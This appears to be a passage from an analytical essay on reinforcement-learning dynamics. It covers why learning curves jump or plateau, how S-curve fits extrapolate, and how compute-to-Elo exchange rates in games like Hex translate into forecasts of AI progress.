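t = ½[F(p_end) − F(p_start)], where F(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.001, the agent takes about 500 units of time to reach 10%, and only about 13 more to reach 90%. After 250 units, it still chooses the good strategy only 0.2% of the time. The time to reach 10% falls to about 47 units if the agent starts from p = 0.01, and rises to about 5,000 if it starts from p = 0.0001. Going from 10% to 90% takes 13 units in every case.

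The long wait has two causes, one for each factor of p. First, the agent learns about the good strategy only when it tries it, which it rarely does at first. Schaul and colleagues attribute the plateaus in their system partly to this dependence of an RL agent on training data it generates itself. Second, when p is small, the softmax turns a given change in the parameters into a very small change in p. If a teacher showed the agent the right choice every time, the equation would become dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)², and the long wait would disappear. Going from 0.1% to 10% would take 2.4 units of time, and going from 10% to 90% would take 6.6.

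Rescoring the agent in log-odds, the scale that underlies Elo ratings, doesn't remove this jump. On that scale, the agent gains about as much between 0.1% and 10% as between 10% and 90%, but it makes the second gain about 35 times faster. The agent does improve at a constant rate on the scale F(p), but some scale can straighten any curve that keeps rising, so finding a smooth metric doesn't show that a jump was unreal.

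The learning rule and the agent's repertoire stay the same throughout. Around time 500, a strategy the agent had always used occasionally becomes common, which an outside observer might mistake for an insight.

Something like this may happen in language models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question each time. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. On one coding question, all 16 earlier answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search, a more efficient method. Training may have made binary search more common rather than introduced it, since a strategy that the original model used 1% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 85% of the time.

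The details of the learning rule affect how abrupt the jump is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding equation for GRPO, a common method for training language models by RL. With a perfect answer checker, the exponents are 3/2 instead of 2. An agent that starts at 0.1% then takes about five times as long to reach 10% as to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 38 times as long under the simpler rule. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem and rescales their rewards, which gives a rare success more weight. In both equations, an agent that starts at exactly zero never learns.

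A third strategy can make the wait far longer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) considers strategies with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The agent soon moves away from the worst strategy, but mostly towards the second best, because it tries that one five times as often as the best. It then needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a starting point that kept an agent near a worse strategy for about 8 million updates. Mei and Osband's modified rule, which gives more weight to actions that are both unlikely and better than average, escapes much sooner from the same starting point. So the length of a plateau depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

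### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment produced a series of new strategies in a single training run. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. Neither team earned points for touching the boxes or ramps. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare.

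At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps, but the hiders took only 10 million more to start locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area beforehand. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last new strategy, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, exploiting a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking every spare box before building.

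The learning algorithm was the same throughout, but each new strategy changed what was worth learning. For example, a ramp is of little use to a seeker until there is a shelter to climb into. The waits for new strategies also ranged from 10 million games to about 270 million, so the timing of one would have been a poor guide to the timing of the next. Box surfing probably took so long because it requires an unusual sequence of actions that agents would rarely try by chance.

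The reward curve alone would have been a poor measure of the agents' progress. In self-play, one team's gain is the other's loss, so both teams can become more skilled while their rewards stay flat. The hiders' reward was still falling after they had learned to defend against box surfing. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and plotted three runs separately as well as their average.

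The jumps also depended on the experimental setup. A standard run took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. When each update used a much smaller batch of data, training never converged. When Baker and colleagues made the playing area less random, fewer of the strategies appeared.

### Abrupt gains in language models

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent example of a jump in RL. They took an old browser game, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and rewrote it as a programming language that no model could have seen before. They trained a language model with about four billion parameters on 742 puzzles of one type and kept 100 more for testing. At the start, the model solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

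Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

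We would expect this from the two-strategy equation if partial credit raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small value. The same model also jumped from near zero to about 70% around step 200 when it learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. But a long plateau doesn't guarantee a jump. On a harder type of factory puzzle, partial credit never produced a complete solution.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied when such training is smooth and when it jumps. They trained two language models to multiply, rewarding only exactly correct answers. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it practised on three-digit or on four-digit numbers, but scored zero for all 1,000 steps when it practised only on five-digit numbers.

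Whether learning looked abrupt depended on which problems Huang and colleagues put in the training mix. Mixing easy and hard problems helped, provided the gaps between them were small. When the smaller model practised on every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length took off soon after the one before it, so accuracy rose in steps. When it practised only on three, six and nine digits, there was a long plateau before the next length took off, and accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero throughout.

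Their theory also connects these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If Δ measures how strongly the model favours the right move at each step, the chance of success on a task of L steps is roughly Δᴸ, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). For 20 steps, the signal is about 25,000 times stronger at Δ = 0.9 than at Δ = 0.5. Using an all-or-nothing score as the reward therefore makes the learning itself sudden, whereas using it only to report results makes steady learning look sudden.

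### Why an abrupt ability can still matter

Even when a smoother metric exists, people may care about the abrupt one. If an agent's per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on a 20-step job that fails at the first mistake rises from about 12% to 82%. A company has little use for the agent at 12% but may well use it at 82%, and the same is true of someone planning a 20-step cyberattack. If the improvement happens within a few months, the practical change is abrupt even though per-step accuracy rose smoothly.

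A smooth metric gives useful warning only if evaluators measure it precisely and know how it relates to the outcome. If mistakes are independent, an estimated success rate of 95% per step, give or take 2 percentage points, implies a 23% to 54% chance of completing a 20-step task. Evaluators often don't know how many steps a dangerous task has, or whether the mistakes are independent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how neural networks work internally, argues that abrupt changes matter for safety because they make a model's future abilities harder to forecast. It adds that a network's behaviour and its internal workings can change at different times. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), for instance, the performance of small networks stayed flat for a long time before improving sharply, and learning which parts of the input to attend to played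 a central role in ending the plateau. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a critical point in training at which fragments of text came together into coherent words.

Internal changes might therefore give some advance notice. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) criticizes earlier research on warning signs for never testing a real forecast, with a date, a margin of error and a count of false alarms. Counting false alarms requires cases in which nothing happens, so the paper includes training runs designed to keep the ability from developing. According to its title, emergence can be forecast for individual runs. If that holds for large models, jumps could be predicted even though they would still be sudden.

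### Checks on a claimed jump

A forecaster who sees a sudden rise in a learning curve can run three checks.

1. **Replot it.** Draw the curve on a linear time axis and work out what share of the run the rise took. In the grokking example it took about 90% of the training. For the two-strategy agent that starts at 0.1%, going from 10% to 90% takes about 13 units out of 513.
2. **Rescore it.** Try partial credit, accuracy per step, or Elo ratings in place of win rates. It is best to choose the alternative before seeing the result, since some scale will always make the curve straight.
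3. **Repeat it with other random seeds.** Plot each run separately and count how many jump, and when. Three seeds are common in this research, but they may not be enough. If 30% of runs jump, there is a 34% chance that none of three runs will. With ten runs, the chance falls to 3%.

AlphaGo Zero's curve does reasonably well on the first two checks, since it shows a graded rating against ordinary time. The third check is harder to apply because DeepMind's three-day and 40-day runs used networks of different sizes, so the longer run did not simply repeat the shorter one with a new seed. The best evidence on repeated runs comes from smaller games such as Hex, where the ratings of Jones's agents rose without sudden spikes.

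## What a plateau shows, and how far an S-curve can be extrapolated

An agent's learning curve can flatten for very different reasons. Some people read a plateau as a sign that AI runs into limits, but whether they are right depends on why the agent stopped improving, and a forecaster usually needs evidence besides the curve to find that out.

### Why learning curves level off

An agent that already plays perfectly cannot improve. Researchers check for this by playing the agent against a solver, a program that finds the best move by exhaustive calculation. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), the largest AlphaZero agents trained on Connect Four levelled off within 10 Elo points of a solver. Jones's best Hex agents played about evenly with a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

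Nobody has a solver for full-sized Go, so AlphaGo Zero can't be checked this way. But the 40-day run, which used a larger network, ended roughly 1,000 points above the three-day run, so the three-day run was still short of perfect play when it slowed.

The gap between the best human and perfect play also varies from game to game. There is no gap in noughts and crosses, because any careful adult can play perfectly, but in Go it was evidently large. Neither example helps much in guessing how far performance in medicine or engineering could rise above human level.

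A network with too few parameters levels off below perfect play however long it trains. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes for 10,000 steps each, repeating every run with six random seeds. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 350 Elo points until the agents approached perfect play, so an agent with ten times its opponent's parameters should score about 88% against it. If a larger network levels off higher after the same kind of training, the smaller one had too few parameters.

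They also found that agents kept improving well past the point where a larger network would have made better use of the compute. A developer with limited compute should therefore stop training long before the plateau. If the trend in these two games holds for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was much too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it, but Connect Four is a much simpler game than Go.

A flat stretch near the bottom of the curve often means that the agent hasn't found the behaviour that earns reward, as in the long wait before a jump in the two-strategy example. A success rate close to zero is a sign of this. Researchers can test for it by helping the agent find the behaviour, perhaps with demonstrations or partial credit. If the agent then starts to learn, the plateau was a failure of exploration.

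In the middle of a curve, learning one skill may be getting in the way of another. Schaul and colleagues call one form of this "ray interference", because their diagram of it looks a little like a ray fish. Their smallest example is an agent that meets two situations, each with its own correct action. It has some parameters for each situation separately, but one shared parameter makes the first action more likely in both. Learning the first situation pushes this parameter up, which makes the agent worse at the second. If J₁ and J₂ are the chances of acting correctly in the two situations, then

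dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ follows the same equation with the subscripts swapped. The first term is the equation for the two-strategy agent, and the second is the interference. Suppose J₁ is 0.05 and J₂ is 0.2. Then J₂ rises at a rate of about 0.044 per unit of time, while J₁ falls at about 0.003. By the time the agent has mastered the second situation, it may so rarely act correctly in the first that it has almost nothing to learn from. Its overall score then sits near half the maximum for a long time.

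When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of skills to eight, the total score climbed in steps, and later plateaus lasted far longer than earlier ones. A forecaster can check for interference by plotting each skill separately and looking for one that stalls while another improves, then starts improving again later. Schaul and colleagues suggest confirming the interference by training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. They also note that many agents in complex environments show no such plateaus.

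A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Averaged over 30 runs, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, although the task had not changed. Most of the network's artificial neurons had gone dormant, the remaining activity had become less varied, and the parameters had kept growing in magnitude.

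The clearest test for this is to train a fresh network on the same material. Dohare and colleagues did this with images. A network that learned 100 categories in batches of five ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Performance held up when they penalised large parameters, as AlphaGo Zero's training rule does, and randomly reset a tiny share of little-used units during training.

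Finally, an agent in self-play can run out of opponents it can learn from. For example, an agent that learns rock-paper-scissors by beating its own latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without getting any better. Schaul and colleagues mention a related danger in training a population of agents, where the quickest early learner can take over and leave little variety. Ratings within the training pool may not reveal either problem, so the agent should also play against old snapshots and agents from other runs.

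Language models that train on a fixed set of problems can run short of useful ones too. Methods like GRPO get no training signal from a problem the model always solves or never solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that their model's estimated performance ceiling rose when they stopped training it on problems it already solved at least 90% of the time.

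Perfect play is the only one of these causes that no training method could get past, because the game itself sets that limit. If the network is too small, the limit applies only to that network. The other causes are faults in a particular training run, and developers can often fix them. None of these causes has to produce a plateau at human level, but a plateau may still occur there, for instance if the agent learns only by imitating people or if the test contains nothing that a good human would get wrong.

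### The log-sigmoid law

If a curve is still rising, a forecaster would like to know where it will level off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying this for RL on language models. They describe a training run with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the training compute spent so far, here in GPU-hours.
- R(C) is the model's average success rate on problems kept out of training.
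- R₀ is the success rate before RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, which the success rate approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steep the rise is.

This is an S-curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, hence "log-sigmoid", but not necessarily on a linear one. With B = 1, for example, the success rate rises fastest at the start and more slowly from then on.

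Early results provide very little information about A. For two runs with R₀ = 0 and B = 1, R = A × C/(C + C_mid).

| Compute C | A = 0.6, C_mid = 60 | A = 0.9, C_mid = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

At C = 5 the two success rates differ by 0.12 percentage points, a relative difference of about 3%. Khatri and colleagues measured success with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. Even if all 16,000 attempts were independent, the sampling error at this success rate would be about 0.17 points, larger than the difference. Yet one model will end up solving a little over half the problems and the other more than four fifths.

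This happens because the formula is close to R = (A/C_mid) × C when C is much smaller than C_mid. From early data, a forecaster can estimate the ratio A/C_mid, which is 0.01 in both runs, but can't distinguish a high, distant ceiling from a low, nearby one. In practice the forecaster has to estimate B as well, so even more curves fit the data.

S-curves in time have the same problem. In the simplest one, a quantity x grows at the rate rx(1 − x/L), where r is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. When x is 1% of L, the ceiling slows growth by only 1%. The main point of *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an essay on LessWrong, is that forecasting means estimating a damping term that the early data may not show at all. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, conclude that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly, unless the data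 run from before the inflection point (where growth begins to slow) to after it.

### How far ahead the fits have worked

In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the formula to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted performance up to 45,000.

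These predictions are good, but they were made from late in the curve. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. According to the formula, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most about three percentage points to the success rate. Such a prediction is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for another 50,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the ceiling from the first 5,000.

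The forecast also depended on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same results, the usual choice for the earlier stage of training in which language models learn to predict text. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, but only 0.74 when they left out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours. The log-sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near there. Khatri and colleagues had good reasons to prefer an S-curve, but someone who started with the power law would have made a very different forecast from the same run.

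Even a well-measured A is the ceiling of only one setup. In an early version of the training method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, though it made little difference to this model once the other improvements were in place. Letting the model write longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and switching to the larger model gave 0.71. Longer answers also moved the midpoint from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so an early comparison would have favored shorter answers despite their lower ceiling.

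Cheng and colleagues tested the same formula in October 2026 on a wider range of tasks. They used two RL runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics plus code. They fitted the formula to the first 200 training steps and extrapolated to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The predictions were good for mathematics tests and for the average across all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

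They also fitted a straight line in log C, which has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. This is expected because an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. Between 30% and 70% of the eventual gain, its slope varies by only about 16%. In the extra 150 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code flattened more like the S-curve.

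Cheng and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, show that a curve can fit the data well and still leave the ceiling uncertain. The model trained on mathematics and code started at 29.4% and had reached 36.7% by step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Depending on the unit, then, the model had made either less than half of its eventual gain or most of it. For the model trained on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues rightly warn that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

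### Must AI progress flatten soon?

People similarly argue that AI progress as a whole must follow an S-curve, because nothing grows exponentially forever, and that the flat part may be close. The debate has centred on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes on its own in half of attempts. GPT-4's was about four minutes. METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019.

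Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They took this to mean that growth had already begun to slow and that a plateau in the near future was plausible. They also described continued exponential growth as plausible, and presented their work as showing that forecasts of it are fragile.

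Ge and colleagues' own forecast is at least as fragile. They fitted their curve by minimising squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR used the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight. Without logarithms, an error of ten minutes counts the same for any model, so the early models, with horizons of a few minutes or less, hardly affect the fit, and the result depends mostly on a handful of recent models. They also fitted a second curve, the product of one S-curve for a language model's basic ability and another for its trained reasoning. This put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the inflection point of the single S-curve and four months after they published.

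Scott Alexander replied in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually bends, but disputes that it will bend just when somebody draws the graph. He lists forecasters who repeatedly and wrongly predicted that a trend was about to level off, including the United Nations on falling birth rates and official forecasters on solar power. He puts Ge and colleagues at the top of the list because the first model released after their analysis broke away from their curve.

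That miss is evidence against the particular curve they drew, but much weaker evidence against the claim that progress is S-shaped, since anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling and a later bend. Being able to refit it doesn't support the claim, because an S-curve whose ceiling can move whenever a new model comes out doesn't predict a slowdown by any particular date. In a LessWrong discussion, *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, one participant argues that including the bend is still better than leaving it out, because it will come. Another replies that this helps only if there is a principled reason for where to place the limit, and that most attempts to date the bend have been far off.

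Alexander's examples are a persuasive warning, but they are all predictions that failed. To know how often predictions of a slowdown go wrong, we would also have to count the ones that came true.

Alexander then offers a default forecast for people who don't trust any model of AI progress. Under what he calls Lindy's Law, a trend that has lasted t years has a 50% chance of lasting at least another t. With the usual distribution behind this rule,

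P(the trend changes within x more years) = x / (t + x)

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so t is 7, and the chance of a change within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The 22% figure depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. Ge and colleagues treat trained reasoning as a separate technology that arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. That would make the trend 20 months old in May 2026, and the same rule would then give a 55% chance of a change within two years. The rule also covers changes in either direction, so part of Alexander's 22% is the chance that progress speeds up. Alexander acknowledges that the rule is meant for people who know nothing about the process, and prefers forecasts based on things like data-centre construction and the rate of algorithmic improvement. The 22% is a reasonable answer to someone who insists on a plateau without giving a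 reason, but it is not a measured probability.

Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies follow S-curves one after another, and their effects multiply, the total can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them passes its inflection point. Their forecast of a plateau therefore assumes that no new technology follows reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmarks behind today's language models, and the recent ones are close together: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design that language models use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and trained reasoning in 2024. Someone else might choose different landmarks, and four dates are weak evidence that a fifth will follow.

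Alexander's example of a record that leveled off is airspeed. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when no government or company wanted to develop the next generation.

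## Converting progress within a training run into progress between systems

AlphaGo Zero's learning curve plots skill against hours of training. DeepMind's machines supplied compute at a roughly constant rate, so those hours are roughly proportional to the compute that made the program stronger. A forecaster who knows how many times more compute a gain in skill takes can work out how long a single run needs to use that much, which can be days. The forecaster can also work out how long a field needs to make its largest runs bigger by the same factor, which can be years.

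### What skill costs in Hex

In Jones's Hex study, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points on the steep part of the frontier. On the 9×9 board, about 2,000 points separate random play from perfect play, so going from one to the other takes roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

A toy model that Christiano pointed out to Jones gives some intuition for why multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of Elo points. Two players each draw random numbers, one for every unit of compute they have, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the other wins two thirds of the time, however many draws they have. This works out to about 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, a little less than Jones measured. Hex might work similarly if compute determines how many strategies an agent can choose from, but Jones regards the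 match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

The compute needed also depends on the size of the problem, so the quickest agent's three hours on one graphics card reflect the small board as much as how quickly AlphaZero learns. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If the pattern continued, a 13×13 board would take 7⁴, or about 2,400, times as much compute as a 9×9 board, and the three hours would become ten months.

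Jones could predict these compute requirements. He fitted the frontier using only the smaller boards and compared its predictions with the results on larger ones, and the error fell exponentially with each board he added to the fit. A spike at some level of compute might have meant that agents had reached a key insight. Jones found none, but he warns that this may be peculiar to a game with such simple rules.

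### From three days to three years

Suppose an agent trains for three days on a fixed set of machines, in a game where the frontier is as steep as in Hex. A gain of 1,000 Elo points takes 10^(1000/500), or 100, times as much compute. The agent has used 1% of its compute after 43 minutes, so it gains its last 1,000 points between then and the end of the third day.

A field can increase training compute a hundredfold by paying for larger runs. If its largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, this takes log 100 / log 4.5, or about 3.1 years. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. The interval gives a range from 2.6 years at sixfold growth to 3.3 years at fourfold growth.

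In general, if a gain takes K times the compute, a training run of length T makes that gain between time T/K and time T. If the compute used in a field's largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, the field takes log K / log g years to make the same gain.

| Gain in Elo | Compute needed | Within a three-day run | Across a field growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10× | from 7.2 hours to the end | 1.4 years |
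| 1,000 | 100× | from 43 minutes to the end | 2.9 years |
| 1,500 | 1,000× | from 4.3 minutes to the end | 4.3 years |
| 2,000 | 10,000× | from 26 seconds to the end | 5.7 years |

The difference arises because a training run doubles its compute faster than a field does. A run doubles the compute it has used by continuing for as long again, so after one hour the next doubling takes an hour, and even the last doubling of a three-day run takes only 36 hours. A field has to buy more chips, use better ones or train for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that each doubling takes 5.2 months.

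Most of a learning curve also repeats progress that earlier systems have already made. Suppose a developer trains a new system from scratch every year, with five times the compute of the last one. For the first fifth of a three-day run, or about 14 hours, the new system is catching up with the old one. In the remaining time it gains 500 × log₁₀ 5, or about 350 points, enough to beat the old system in 88% of games. The curve shows the whole climb from random play, but the best available system has improved by only 350 points in a year.

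This matters for takeoff in Ngo's sense, from human level to superintelligence. If last year's system finished just below human level, this year's will pass human level in a matter of days during its training run and finish up to 350 points above it. But the next system won't arrive for another year, and on this schedule no system gets 1,000 points past human level for almost three years.

### How rough the sum is

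The calculation assumes that a single run follows the frontier, but no run does so exactly. A large network starts below the frontier, because a smaller one would be stronger with the same small amount of compute. It then climbs to the frontier and eventually falls behind larger networks. An agent that finishes on the frontier has therefore climbed more steeply than the frontier. It might have gained its last 1,000 points while its compute grew 20-fold instead of 100-fold, in which case it began gaining them in the fourth hour instead of the 43rd minute. An agent that trains far past the point where it meets the frontier climbs more slowly at the end, as Neumann and Gros found when they averaged their Connect Four runs. The gain still takes days in either case.

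The frontier is a better guide to the field, because developers can choose a new network size for each budget. It was almost as steep when Neumann and Gros averaged six runs for each network size, which suggests that it doesn't reflect only the luckiest runs.

The growth rate is less certain and may not last. It comes from language models because no game has had such steady investment. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing compensated, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years. Better algorithms would shorten the wait, so takeoff models usually use effective compute, which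 accounts for them.

### Hex is unusually steep

The exchange rate between compute and skill varies a great deal from game to game. Researchers often express it as an exponent. Give each player a strength γ, so that A beats B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). An Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, and a rating that rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C means that

γ ∝ C^α, where α = (Elo points per tenfold increase)/400

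*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relationship to group playing strength with measures where multiplying compute multiplies performance, though usually by a smaller factor.

Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of 0.55, or only 220 points per tenfold increase, in both Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits, the exponent was 0.37, or 148 points. They calculate that Jones's results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3.

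Elo ratings also work for single-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) set aside 1,024 versions of each game and had every agent play them all. For each pair of agents, the one that scored higher on a version counted as the winner. Ten times the compute added 241 Elo points in StarPilot, the shooting game, and 224 in Craftax, a game of exploring, fighting and descending through dungeons.

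| Game | Elo per tenfold increase | Compute for 1,000 Elo | Time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 100× | 2.9 years |
| StarPilot | 241 | 14,000× | 5.9 years |
| Craftax | 224 | 29,000× | 6.4 years |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 35,000× | 6.5 years |
| Oware | 148 | 5.7 million× | 9.7 years |

Three years is therefore the quick end of the range. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so much steeper. They suggest the cause may be the type of game, or that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider while they kept the depth fixed. They also warn against taking the exact exponents too seriously, because different training settings could change them, and their largest Oware networks trained badly. A gain of 1,000 points also means different things in different games, since it might take an agent from hopeless to competent in one and from competent to nearly perfect in another.

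Learning curves are even more misleading about the field when the frontier is shallow. In Connect Four, a three-day run would reach 1/35,000 of its compute after about seven seconds, when the agent had hardly begun to learn. The agent's rating must therefore rise much more steeply than the frontier, so its learning curve is a poor guide to how little the next tenfold increase in compute will add to the best attainable rating.

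### Whether the exchange rate holds

Zheng and colleagues fitted their straight lines to runs of up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, then used them to predict the ratings from runs ten and a hundred times as large. The tenfold predictions were within 45 points. At a hundredfold, both agents finished about 80 points below the prediction, though the Craftax agent scored 54% of the maximum, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%.

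Those misses are small for such a long extrapolation, but they may indicate flattening. Over the final tenfold increase, a Craftax agent with the recommended network size gained about 123 points, while the line predicted 224. In StarPilot the gain was 210, against a predicted 241. One step in two games isn't enough to establish a slowdown, but if the lines are bending, the same gain will take a field even longer than the table suggests.

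Using more compute to train a larger network can also make an agent worse. In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think that both networks first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting when they learned to reach the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from training on more gameplay with the same compute. They connect this to ray interference and doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

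Checkers and Oware have a similar problem. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with other settings were stronger. In both games, many different lines of play lead to a small set of endings, so late positions come up unusually often in training. The largest networks became better at judging these positions and worse at judging early ones, which matter more. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would therefore have led a developer to spend more on a larger network that played worse.

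### Why intrinsic performance can't date anything

Intrinsic performance, the measure Hilton and colleagues used to straighten uneven learning curves, could be used to do this conversion for any game, but its power law on the frontier holds by definition because it measures skill in units of compute. A hundred times the compute counts as a hundred times the performance, even if the agent's play has barely improved.

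Hilton and colleagues did make a real finding about how to spend a budget. If N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game and I is intrinsic performance, then

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first term is large when the network is too small, and the second when it has had too little training. A developer can use the formula to decide when to stop enlarging the network and start training for longer. To find out how much better the agent will then play, the developer needs a measure of skill that isn't derived from compute.

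They found such a measure in CoinRun, where an agent either reaches a coin or fails. On the easy version, failures per success fell in proportion to I^(−0.40). A hundredfold increase in compute therefore cuts this ratio by a factor of 6.3, so an agent that fails 20% of levels would then fail about 4%. On the hard version the exponent was −0.48, which gives a factor of 9.1. In a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, ratings also rose regularly with compute but fell behind the trend at the high end, perhaps because that family of networks was nearing its limit.

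An exchange rate of this kind can be used to estimate how long it takes to get from one level of skill to another, but not when a field will reach the first level. For a network of a given size, Hilton and colleagues found that efficient training took about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on recognising handwritten digits. One likely reason is that a Dota agent often waits a long time to learn whether an action was good. When they made it unclear which guess had earned which reward in the digit task, the training needed rose roughly linearly with the number of guesses involved.

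### Ten months of OpenAI Five

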